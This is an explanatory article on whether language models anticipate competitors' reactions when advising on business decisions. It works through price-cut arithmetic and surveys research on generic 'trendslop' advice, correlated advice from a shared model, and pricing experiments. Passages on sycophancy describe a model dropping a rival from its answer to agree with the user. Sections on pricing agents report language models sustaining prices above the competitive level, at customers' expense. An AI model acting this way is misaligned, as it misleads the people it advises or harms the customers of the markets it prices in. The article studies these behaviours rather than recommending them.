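# Do language models anticipate other actors' strategic responses when giving advice?

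## What does it mean for advice to anticipate a response?

Large language models are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, and people now consult them about all kinds of decisions. The results of many of these decisions depend on how someone else reacts. For example, a nearby shop may match a price cut, an employer may refuse a request for a raise, and a competition regulator may block a merger. An "other actor" is anyone whose reaction changes the result of the user's plan.

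Advice anticipates a response when the adviser works out what other actors will probably do once the plan is under way and takes this into account in the recommendation. Researchers have mostly studied this skill by having the model play a game or simulation and choose its own moves. Advising a user who will carry out the plan is harder in one respect, because a player usually receives the rules, the list of opponents and the payoffs, while a user often describes the plan from only one side and may not mention the other actor at all.

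### The weather and the rival

A shopkeeper deciding whether to cut prices faces someone who can see the decision and respond to it, whereas a farmer deciding when to harvest faces uncertainty about rain, which his decision doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with a rock and a person. To kick a rock down a hill, you need to know its mass, the slope and how firmly it sits in the ground. A person may dodge or hit back, and which he does depends partly on what he expects you to do next.

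The same article describes a fugitive who can cross a river by a safe bridge, a bridge under falling rocks or a bridge full of cobras. If nobody is on the far bank, he weighs the risk of each bridge (say 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras) against the trouble of reaching it. If an armed pursuer is on the far bank, the safe bridge is the obvious place for her to wait, so it may no longer be safe. Each of them then has to reason about the other's reasoning.

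The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), did not think this difference was fundamental. He held that the acts of other agents are "just facts about an uncertain world", on a par with natural disasters, and that rational choice needs no special rules for them. But even on his view, what other people want is evidence about what they will do. A rival that has just lost customers to a price cut has a reason to lower its own prices that it did not have the day before. The adviser therefore needs the probability of a reaction given the plan. An adviser who judges the plan as if the other actors will keep doing what they do now is making the static assumption, which is a mistake on either view whenever the plan gives them a reason to change.

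Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of these situations. A conjecture is a belief, usually with probabilities attached, about what another actor will do. A best response is the action that gives an actor the highest expected payoff, given its conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the best response to it can be disastrous. In a Nash equilibrium, each actor's action is a best response to what the others actually do, so no actor can gain by changing only its own action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reaching an equilibrium normally requires players to have correct conjectures about each other, and that it is not obvious how they would form them when they choose simultaneously. An adviser therefore cannot just calculate the equilibrium and assume that the other side will act accordingly.

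### A price cut, worked through

Two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $6 a unit. Each charges $10 and sells 100 units a month, for a profit of $400. The owner of one shop plans to cut the price to $9 and asks a model whether this is a good idea.

| User's price | Rival's price | User's monthly profit | Rival's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 100 × $4 = $400 | 100 × $4 = $400 |
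| $9 | $10 | 150 × $3 = $450 | 60 × $4 = $240 |
| $9 | $9 | 110 × $3 = $330 | 110 × $3 = $330 |

On the static assumption, the rival stays at $10, the user sells 50% more units, and the user's profit rises by $50 a month. But after the cut, the rival would earn $240 by holding its price and $330 by matching, so matching is its best response. Once it matches, the user earns $70 a month less than before the cut.

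The user cannot be certain of a match. If its probability is *p*, the expected monthly profit from cutting is 450(1 − *p*) + 330*p*, or 450 − 120*p*. This exceeds $400 only if *p* is below 50/120, about 42%.

Even if the rival is certain to match the price cut, the user's profit depends on how soon it does. If the rival takes *t* months, the user's profit over a year is 450*t* + 330(12 − *t*), against $4,800 from leaving the price alone. The two are equal at seven months ($3,150 before the match and $1,650 after it), so over a year the cut raises profit only if the rival takes longer than that to respond. A neighbouring shop that can see the new price in the window would probably respond sooner.

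This all depends on the rival being able to see the cut and respond to it. If each shop instead had to set its price once, in secret, cutting would be the better choice whatever the other did. A shop that cut would earn $450 rather than $400 if the other stayed at $10 and, since the shops are alike, $330 rather than $240 if the other also cut. Both shops would end up at $9, the game's only Nash equilibrium, although both would earn more at $10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two cases differ in whether each side knows the other's choice before making its own. Which shop chooses first doesn't matter if neither can see what the other has done.

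The $400 baseline also depends on the rival not cutting its price first. The rival has some reason not to, because prices are on public display and it would face the same arithmetic and the same likely response. If the user has learned that the rival is about to cut anyway, holding the current price will not preserve the $400, and the argument against cutting no longer applies.

### Four steps from plan to advice

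To get from the owner's question to a sound answer, an adviser has to do four things:

1. Name the actors who matter.
2. Infer their incentives.
3. Predict their response.
4. Change the plan accordingly.

At the first step, an adviser may find no one whose response matters. A small seller in a huge market can treat the price as given, and a monopolist with thousands of small customers need not worry about how any one of them will respond. Advice that dwells on competitors in such cases wastes the user's time. In the example, the rival clearly matters, but the owner's question may not mention it.

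A small change in the rival's incentives can reverse the answer. The rival in the example matches the price cut because its unit cost is $6. With a unit cost of *c*, it would earn 110(9 − *c*) by matching and 60(10 − *c*) by holding, which are equal at *c* = $7.80. A rival with higher costs earns more by keeping its price at $10 and losing the customers, so the user's cut succeeds. An adviser that assumes competitors always match would get this case wrong, so a good one would ask what the user knows about the rival's costs.

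People often give up at this point and call the other side irrational. In *Inside the Competitor's Mindset*, the economist Horn reports a survey covering 13 types of strategic decision, in which the median answer was that competitors acted irrationally 26 to 50% of the time. Horn thinks competitors are not irrational. If so, many of these respondents had probably missed something about what their competitors wanted or knew.

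The third step should produce probabilities and a rough timetable, because the rival may not choose its best response or act immediately. It may not notice the cut, or may take two months to approve a new price list. The first three steps are useful to the user only if the fourth uses the prediction to revise the plan. The owner might keep the price at $10, offer private discounts to a few large customers, or compete on something that takes longer to copy. Advice that still recommends the cut and only adds a warning that competitors may respond has not changed the plan.

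A model can succeed at one step and fail at the next. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested language models as players in negotiations and found that they often identified what the other side wanted but still failed to use this to get better bargains. A test of one step is therefore weak evidence about the next.

### Two ways to explain an omission

A model that approves the price cut without mentioning the rival may be going along with the user, or it may be unable to work out what the rival will do. The first is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user wants or believes and away from what the model would otherwise say. Agreement alone does not establish sycophancy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a paper on detecting and reducing it, counts an answer as sycophantic only if the user's stated belief changed it. To apply this to the shop, one would ask for advice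 twice, once neutrally and once with the owner saying that the cut is sure to win the market. If the model mentions the rival only in the neutral answer, the owner's confidence caused the omission.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader rule. It counts a response as sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces what the paper calls epistemic integrity, which includes scrutiny of premises and completeness of relevant alternatives. Under this rule, an answer can be sycophantic even when every sentence in it is true, if the model has moved towards the owner's view by leaving out the rival. The definition does not establish whether models do this, which requires evidence about sycophancy.

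A model has a capability limit if it cannot work out the other actor's response even when asked directly and neutrally, as in "The other shop sees the cut. What will it probably do?" One wrong answer is not enough to show such a limit; convincing evidence requires failures across several reasonable versions of the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording, and a model's result can likewise depend on the prompt's format or on limits on its output.

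Neither definition covers a model that answers correctly when asked directly about the rival but leaves the rival out whenever nobody asks, whatever the user seems to believe. This behaviour is not unusual, because experienced managers do something very similar.

### How often people think about the response

*Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003; published in *Marketing Science* in 2005) examines what executives consider when they make a decision. It distinguishes three kinds of thinking about competitors: describing a rival's strengths and past behaviour, predicting what the rival will do next, and predicting how the rival will react to the manager's own move. Only the last avoids the static assumption, and an analysis can describe competitors in detail without predicting how they will react.

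In the first study, MBA students asked managers what the key considerations had been in a recent decision, and what questions they would ask before making a similar move today. Of the interviews that gave complete information, 57 were about prices and 44 about new products. Looking back, more than half of the managers mentioned competitors' past or current behaviour, but only 5% of those who had changed a price and 2% of those who had launched a product mentioned how competitors might react. When describing what they would ask next time, 18% of the pricing managers mentioned competitors' reactions, and several managers regretted not having considered them the first time.

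The 47 executives in the second study were taking part in Markstrat3, a business simulation in which competitors' actions were known to strongly affect each firm's results. Even so, 17% mentioned rivals' reactions when considering a price cut, 4% when choosing a market to enter, and none when considering a larger advertising budget. Across both studies, 6% mentioned rivals' reactions, while 89% mentioned internal matters such as costs and capacity.

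These figures show what managers bring up when asked an open question, not how well they could predict a reaction if asked to, so they are not evidence of a limit on managers' ability. They do give a human baseline for advice. A model that raised the rival's reaction in one out of five answers about pricing would do about as well as these managers, though a fair comparison would require asking both the same open question.

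Montgomery and colleagues showed the combined results to another 96 experienced managers, most of whom found them plausible. Ninety per cent of this group explained managers' neglect of competitors' reactions by saying that internal factors mattered more, 81% pointed to the culture of the firm (such as a focus on short-term returns or the need to justify decisions to colleagues), and 58% cited uncertainty about competitors that could not be resolved. Only 11.5% of the answers mentioned difficulty getting information. Only 2% of the managers said that the competitors had little effect on one another, which would have been the best justification for ignoring reactions. These answers suggest that managers neglect reactions mainly because they expect little benefit from thinking about them, and less because doing so takes too much effort. However, these are managers' explanations of other managers'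 behaviour, so they are better evidence of how the neglect looks from inside a firm than of its causes.

The managers' low expectations have some basis. The article cites two earlier studies in which the most common response to a competitor's move was no response. In the price-cut example, if the rival usually does nothing, the chance that it matches the cut could be below 42%, and the owner would be right to go ahead. But managers may also underestimate reactions because they fail to see most of them, and so don't learn from experience that reactions matter. In a simulation that Clark and Montgomery ran in 1996, managers missed 79% of competitors' reactions, and their firms performed worse as a result.

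Experiments on market entry show a related neglect. Entrants have to predict who else will enter and how good they will be, which is closer to the game with secret prices than to predicting a rival's response to a visible move. Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) starts from the finding that a large majority of people rate themselves above average on things like driving ability and income prospects. Participants chose whether to enter a contest decided by either skill or chance. Too many entered when skill counted, and the excess was pronounced among people who had volunteered for the experiment because they thought they were skilled. Camerer and Lovallo called their explanation reference group neglect. As Collins describes it in *Overconfidence*, the volunteers seemed to forget that the others had volunteered for the same reason.

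Ignoring competitors can make people too cautious as well as too bold. A later experiment by Moore and colleagues, which Collins also summarises, found that entrepreneurs gave too much weight to their own situation and too little to their competitors'. Too many entered when the industry looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. They overlooked that an industry that is hard for them is hard for everyone else too, so an adviser that takes competitors seriously will sometimes have to tell a hesitant user to go ahead.

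## What do models recommend when asked for business strategy?

Managers often leave competitors' reactions out of their decisions, so a model that raised them would be a useful adviser. But the main study of models' strategy advice found that they give every company much the same recommendations. In that study, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven either-or choices to ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5 (through OpenAI's API).

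One choice was between differentiation (charging more for something distinctive) and commoditisation (selling a standard product at the lowest cost). Another was between automation (replacing workers with technology) and augmentation (using technology to help them). The others were long-term or short-term results, collaboration or competition, decentralisation or centralisation, radical or incremental innovation, and exploring new markets or getting more out of existing ones.

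Romasanta and colleagues gave each model each choice 50 times. On most choices, the models' answers clustered tightly on the same side. They overwhelmingly recommended differentiation and consistently favoured augmentation and the long term. The models differed substantially only on whether to explore new markets, which ChatGPT strongly favoured. The researchers call this kind of advice "trendslop" because they think it follows management fashion rather than the company's situation.

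To see whether better prompts would help, the researchers ran more than 15,000 further trials on ChatGPT. They reversed the order of the options, told the model that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. For differentiation and augmentation, none of these changes made the usual answer as much as 2% less likely. For the other five choices, the answers moved by 22% on average, sometimes towards the usual answer and sometimes away from it. Most of this movement came from reversing the options, which made the usual answer 19% less likely.

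In a second set of more than 15,000 trials, the researchers varied the type of organization (a multinational, a technology startup, a bank, a healthcare provider or a nonprofit) and how much they described it, from only naming the industry to giving a detailed account. Adding context shifted the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. Detailed descriptions weakened the models' usual preferences but did not remove them. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes 15,000 simulations across seven models, but the evidence that prompts and context make little difference comes from ChatGPT alone.

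When ChatGPT did not have to pick one option, it often recommended both, such as differentiation together with the lowest costs. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because the two strategies need conflicting abilities and a firm that tries both may do neither well. This objection is weaker for some of the other choices, since a large company can run a research laboratory while improving its existing products. But advice to do both is unhelpful to a company worried about competitors' reactions, because it leaves open whether the company will provoke low-cost competitors or differentiated ones.

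### Do the competitors affect the advice?

The study had no correct answers and did not require the models to predict how any competitor would react, so it can't show directly that the models ignored competitors. But if advice hardly changes between a startup and a construction company, it can't depend much on who the competitors are.

Recommending the same strategy every time is sound only if that strategy is the best option whatever competitors do, and differentiation rarely is. If every bakery in a town already sells expensive sourdough, a newcomer may do better with cheap white bread. In the price-cut example, the right answer depended on the rival's costs. Collaboration, which the models also recommended repeatedly, requires another firm's agreement.

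This inference would be safer if the researchers had varied the competitors. They varied only the industry and the organisation, and an average shift of 11% could hide a few cases in which the advice reversed. A cleaner test would describe the same company twice and change only its main competitor. The competitor would have the lowest costs in the industry in one version, and high costs and a famous brand in the other. If a model recommended differentiation just as often in both versions, it would not be taking the competitor into account.

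### Is it really fashion?

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the text that models learn from. In news, social media and popular business books, differentiation and collaboration sound good, while "commoditisation" and "hierarchy" sound outdated. A model trained to predict such text will tend to favour the same ideas. Walmart and Costco have done very well by keeping costs low, but people write far more online about unique products than about efficient supply chains.

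This is plausible, but the article reports no experiment that tests it, such as replacing the loaded words with neutral ones. Fashion also doesn't explain why the order of the options matters so much, or why models that learned from much the same internet disagree about exploring new markets. The options may also not have been equally attractive. The article defines commoditisation as accepting "price-taker status" while keeping costs low, which is a poor description of a low-cost company like Walmart. If the prompts used similar wording, the models had a good reason to choose differentiation. Differentiation may also be the safer choice for a company the adviser knows little about, since only one firm in a market can have the lowest costs.

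Models appear to take at least some account of the particular business when they judge a plan. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found that the models of the time could already write and evaluate startup plans about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which models ranked 30 technology ventures that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so no model could have seen the results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, which it could not have done if it had ignored the details of each venture. The human evaluators, who included 346 experienced managers, scored between 0.04 and 0.45.

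However, a Kickstarter campaign's success depends on many small backers who decide separately and aren't planning countermoves. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, argues that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure. Researchers can easily measure how much money a venture raised, but they can't observe how a competitor would have reacted to a plan that nobody carried out. A model could therefore rate business plans accurately and still give poor advice about competitors.

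### When both shops ask the same model

Generic advice creates another problem when competitors receive it too. Suppose both owners in the price-cut example ask the same model at the same time whether to cut their price from $10 to $9. If the model makes the static assumption, it predicts that each owner's monthly profit will rise from $400 to $450. Both cut, and each earns only $330 because the other shop received the same advice.

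If the model instead expects each shop to match the other's cut quickly, it advises both owners to hold their prices. Each keeps the $400, and customers still pay $10. The owners have never spoken to each other, but their shared adviser has kept prices up. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) quotes a US Justice Department official who thinks companies should ask whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors.

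The case is harder if the shops set their prices only once and in secret. Cutting then earns more whatever the other shop does. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of a choice, recommends cutting, because one owner's price has no effect on the other's. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice is evidence for. If the same model is answering the same question in both shops, its advice to cut is evidence that the other shop will cut too. Evidential decision theory therefore compares the $330 from both cutting with the $400 from both holding, and recommends that both hold.

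The match does not have to be perfect. Let *q* be the probability that the other shop copies this shop's choice. Holding earns 400*q* + 240(1 − *q*), if a shop that doesn't copy a hold cuts its price. What cutting earns depends on what the other shop does when it doesn't copy a cut:

- If it holds, cutting earns 330*q* + 450(1 − *q*), and holding is better when *q* is above 75%.
- If it cuts anyway, cutting earns $330 for certain, and holding is better when *q* is above about 56%.

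Owners can also ignore the model's advice, which lowers *q* even if the model always gives both owners the same answer. At 70%, for example, the right advice depends on which of these assumptions is true.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that models made both assumptions in their written reasoning, but more often assumed that an opponent who didn't copy them would act in its own interest. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the secret pricing game. Cooperating corresponds to holding the price, and defecting corresponds to cutting it. Before each game, the researchers told the model how similar it was to its opponent, from 0% to 100%.

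When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of the nine models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, reaching that point between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and less often above that level. Models mostly justified cooperating by arguing that it was in their own interest, and rarely by appealing to the good of both players.

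In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. By this logic, the two shops could face the same problem even if they used different models, as long as the models tend to give the same answer.

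Many models can take correlated choices into account when a prompt points them out, but they don't always check whether the correlation is real. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, and only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise. When a model is giving advice, though, the shop owner probably doesn't know that his rival is asking the same model, so he won't mention it. None of these experiments tested whether a model would take this into account without being told.

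### When the shops need different advice

Sometimes two competitors would both do better if they received different advice. Suppose two shops in the same town are each considering adding a repair service, and the town has enough customers for only one. A model that recommends the service to both shops gives each of them bad advice, although it would be good advice if only one shop added the service.

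Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models can avoid each other in this way. They asked 16 models and a group of human participants open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some players earned a reward for giving the same answer as another player, and others for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of humans. When rewarded for differing, copies of a model still agreed 27% of the time, and humans 4%.

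The models often wrote in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure, but two copies could then settle on the same obscure answer. Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy had little effect. Results improved when the model wrote a long list of valid answers and then picked one at random. An adviser could do the same with business ideas, although each owner would then sometimes get a lower-ranked idea.

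Ballestero and colleagues also give a hiring example that is closer to real advice. Two firms use AI to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive, and each system can focus on CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both systems read the CVs, an applicant with a misleadingly good CV fools both firms, and 69% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If one reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, the figure is 73%. A firm asking which document to use would therefore need to know which one its competitor was using.

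Using models from different developers reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. In these experiments, pairs of different models agreed less often than identical copies did, but they had the same trouble avoiding each other. The seven models Romasanta and colleagues tested also came from several developers, and most still recommended the same strategies.

Models differ much more in how willing they are to cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations of OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If models advise as they play, which Affonso did not test, the two shop owners could get opposite advice about holding their prices, and either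 could get different advice after a software update. However, Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion in simulated markets with four sellers.

### An industry that hands its strategy to AI

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, also published in *Strategy Science*, presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm lets its own AI agent choose its strategy. The agents are idealised learners, not language models. Each has a catalogue of possible business models. In every period, it forecasts what each business model would earn, picks the one with the highest forecast and updates its forecasts from the result. It gets results only for the business models it has tried.

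The paper proves that such an industry eventually comes very close to a self-confirming equilibrium. In this state, each agent makes the best choice given its forecasts, and its forecasts are accurate for the choices it makes. Its forecasts for choices it never makes can stay wrong forever. The result need not be a Nash equilibrium, because an agent might have earned more from a choice it never tries.

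An example with two firms shows how this can keep profits high. Each firm decides how much to produce, at a cost of 10 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. The table leaves out a third, much higher output level that the firms could choose.

| Firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 47.5 | 1,125 |
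| 22.5 | 30 | 47.5 | 844 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 |

At the start, each agent expects to earn 837 by producing 22.5 units and 778 by producing 30, so both produce 22.5. The price is usually 55 (the paper adds some random noise), which is better than they expected, so they keep producing that amount. Neither discovers that it could earn 1,125 by producing 30 while the other stays at 22.5. Prices remain high without any agreement or the threats of retaliation that economists normally use to explain collusion. The outcome depends on the agents' initial beliefs, which were chosen to make the logic clear, so the example doesn't show how often this would happen in real industries.

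These agents learn what usually happens after their own moves, without working out what their rivals want. Their forecasts are therefore least reliable for new moves, which are what people mostly ask for advice about. A language model, by contrast, can reason from a rival's costs about a price cut that nobody has tried. The paper's claim covers only the business models that firms put into practice, and the paper allows that an AI might discuss untried options.

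When firms learn from one another, their beliefs about their market can also become less accurate. A model that learns about an industry mainly from what other firms have done is partly learning from earlier AI advice if those firms were following models. The situation is similar to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, where people win by picking the faces that most others will pick, whatever they think of the faces. A shared model makes it easier to guess what everyone else will do. The more a firm gains from doing the same as its competitors, the more reason it has to follow the model, even when its own information about customers or costs suggests a different choice.

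In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a human manager can break the pattern by looking for a cheaper way of doing business and adding it to the catalogue. She does so only if

*ηδ*<sup>*d*</sup>(2*ω* − 1)*s*/(1 − *δ*) > *K* + *φ* + *η*(1 − *δ*<sup>*d*</sup>)*V*.

The left side is the expected gain. The search succeeds with probability *η* and, once the market has settled again after *d* periods, saves *s* per period. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of one unit of money received a period from now, and *ω* is the probability that the market returns to high profits instead of fierce competition. On the right side, *K* is the cost of the search, *φ* is the expected loss from rivals' retaliation or from the disruption, and *V* is the value of leaving things as they are.

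Because the formula sets the loss from fierce competition equal to the gain from a return to high profits, the manager never goes ahead unless *ω* is above 50%. The formula probably understates the risk, since the paper elsewhere describes profits as approaching zero in the competitive outcome. A high *V* also makes the search less worthwhile, so managers in the most profitable industries have the least reason to try anything new. Both *φ* and *ω* depend on how rivals will react, and the manager has to estimate them herself because her AI agent has no experience with untried business models.

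## Does a model's advice help people whose opponents respond?

Researchers can test whether a model's advice takes rivals into account by giving it to people who face real opponents and seeing how they do, but few have tried this. In the most detailed attempt, *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), 966 people competed in pairs as online sellers, and some of them could consult a chatbot. The chatbot had no significant effect on prices or profits.

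### Pricing against a rival

In each of 50 periods, a simulated customer bought one unit from whichever seller charged less, and a coin toss settled ties. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10. Units cost nothing to make, so the seller who made the sale earned the full price and the other earned nothing. After the first period, the sellers took turns changing their prices.

Participants automated their prices using a dashboard modelled on the repricing software that Amazon sellers use. They chose a starting price, a rule to follow after making the last sale and another to follow after losing it. A rule could keep the current price, switch to a specific price, change the price by a set amount, or match, undercut or exceed the rival's last price. A final setting determined what happened when a rule would give a price outside the permitted range. The dashboard allowed 67,068 distinct strategies.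 Each pair of sellers played five rounds of 50 periods, and after each round both sellers saw the results and could change their rules.

Nobody could step in during a round, so sellers had to build any prediction about the rival into their rules. Suppose the rival starts at 10, keeps its price after a sale and matches the other seller's price after losing one. A seller who does the same makes half the sales at 10 and so earns 5 points a period. A seller who also starts at 10 but always undercuts by 1 earns about 2.1 points a period over the whole round, because the rival matches every cut and both are charging 2 within about 17 periods. A seller who made the static assumption might expect to earn 9 a period by undercutting.

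If the rival always charges 2, however, a seller can't do better than charging 2 as well. Hillenbrand and colleagues calculated that every price from 2 to 10 can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, so a seller can't choose a good rule without some guess about the rival's rule.

The researchers assigned pairs at random to six versions of the dashboard:

| Help given to both sellers | Average market price |
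|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| Written warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| Warning, plus a chatbot that reinforced it | 4.15 |
| Warning, plus a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Warning, plus a one-click rule: start at 10, then match | 5.28 |

The market price is the lower of the two sellers' prices, and each seller's average profit is half the market price. The warning was that aggressive price cuts can lead the sellers to keep undercutting each other. It included advice to start with a high price and, after losing a sale, match the rival's price instead of undercutting it.

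The chatbot was Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. The researchers instructed it to explain trade-offs without pushing sellers towards a choice, and to offer two options if someone asked for a rule. From the second round on, they also gave it the previous round's results and explicitly told it to work out how the rival's rule behaved and what its designer was trying to achieve.

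Even so, each seller's profit was only 0.045 points a period higher with the neutral chatbot, a difference that chance could easily explain. Undercutting rules made up about 34% of all rules with the chatbot and 35% without it. Adding a chatbot to the written warning had no further detectable effect.

Profit is an imperfect measure of anticipation, because a seller can do well simply by facing a rival who doesn't compete hard on price. Hillenbrand and colleagues also calculated a more direct measure they call optimality, which is a rule's profit as a share of the most that any rule could have earned against the same rival. The undercutter in the example earned 2.1 points a period out of a possible 5, so it would score about 42%.

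The researchers scored each pair by multiplying the two sellers' scores. On this measure, pairs with the neutral chatbot did about as well as pairs with no help. Pairs with the menu or the one-click rule did better than pairs with no help, perhaps because both sellers saw the same ready-made rules, which fit each other well.

Within the two chatbot groups, sellers who consulted the chatbot scored about 6 percentage points higher on optimality than those who did not. They also earned slightly more, but the difference was not significant. This is the experiment's only evidence that the chatbot improved anticipation, and it is weak because sellers chose whether to consult it. Those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

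The chatbot that reinforced the warning is a clearer example of changed behaviour without better anticipation. Sellers in that group earned more than those with the neutral chatbot, but their rules scored about 5 points lower on optimality, a borderline statistically significant difference. They priced less aggressively, which helped both sellers, but their rules were no better suited to the rival they faced.

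The neutral chatbot may have failed partly because many people stopped using it. The share who sent it a message fell from 62% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. The chatbot was also a fairly old model with instructions to hold back, so a newer model that gave direct recommendations might do better.

### Why predicting a rival can keep prices high

The written warning raised prices mainly by leading sellers to set higher starting prices. Once Hillenbrand and colleagues accounted for starting prices, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. Customers bought one unit in every period whatever the price, so sellers gained each extra point at their customers' expense.

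An adviser that correctly predicts retaliation will often have the same effect. In the price-cut example, the owner keeps his price the same and customers go on paying $10. This can happen even if the two shops use different advisers.

Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites the folk theorem, a standard result that firms can sustain such collusion if and only if they are patient enough.

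To see why, suppose that if either of the two shops cuts its price, both charge $9 from the next month on. With a monthly discount factor of *δ*, holding the price is worth 400/(1 − *δ*), and cutting it is worth 450 + 330*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding is better if *δ* is above 50/120, or about 42%. This equals the earlier threshold for *p*, the probability of a match, because *δ* weights the months after a match as *p* weighted the possibility of one. Any shop that expects to be in business next month has a *δ* well above this threshold.

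Companies already sell this kind of advice. Hillenbrand and colleagues quote Seller Snap, a repricing software company, recommending a "cooperative strategy" to Amazon sellers because competitors will respond to any price change.

The evidence is less clear that a seller gains by following such advice when the rival has had no help. To check whether the higher prices depended on both sellers getting the same help, the researchers ran everyone's first-round rules against those of every seller who had received no help. The one-click group's prices were 0.63 above the baseline, compared with 1.85 when its members played each other over five rounds. The warning alone still added 0.33, and the neutral chatbot added nothing. But these market prices don't show how the two sellers divided the profit. A seller who starts at 10 against a rival who starts at 6 loses the first sale, so some of the gain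 may have gone to the rival.

### When models set the rules themselves

Hillenbrand and colleagues also had models play the game in place of people. They used Llama 3.3, as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, each with and without its reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Each of the five configurations played 50 games against a copy of itself, with almost the same instructions as the human sellers.

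Llama's prices were lower than those of people with no help, which may be another reason its advice achieved so little. The newer models charged more, especially with reasoning switched on, and GLM-5 with reasoning reached higher prices than any other group, human or model. The reasoning models mostly started with a high price and then copied their rival's, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.

Tit-for-tat is a sensible choice for a seller who expects the rival to match price cuts, but the high prices alone don't show that the models predicted anything about their opponents. A model that always started at 10 and then matched its rival would do very well against copies of itself without predicting what they would do. Because the models competed against copies of themselves, the results also reflect the problem of rivals getting identical advice.

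The researchers therefore ran 75 more games that covered every pairing of the five configurations. The average price was 3.55, about the same as for people with no help. It was 5.20 in the 15 games where both sides used reasoning, but ten of those games still matched a configuration with itself. The low average may also be due more to Llama's low prices than to variety itself, which would fit Lee's finding about mixed markets. Testing for anticipation would require matching each model with fixed opponents, some soft and some aggressive, and checking whether it changed its rule to suit them.

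Research on collusion between automated sellers began with simpler programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these programs have limited use in real markets because they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models can start setting prices from plain-English instructions. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, as evidence that language models can also reach prices above the competitive level.

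Most of this research has used identical or nearly identical sellers, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which examines sellers that differ from one another. The research also studies models as players rather than as advisers. A human seller can ignore a model's advice, and many participants in the pricing experiment never asked for any.

### Advice in a three-way negotiation

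People also ignored or changed much of the advice they received in a bargaining experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In each game, three players held chips of different colours, and each knew only their own values for the colours. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. To make a good offer, a player had to use the others' earlier offers and answers to guess what they valued.

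The 243 participants played three games each, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each game:

- An adviser recommended an offer or an answer, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on the player's own plan.
- A delegate made the move itself, with no chance for the player to veto it.

All three players in a group had access to the same kind of help, and could decline it on any turn.

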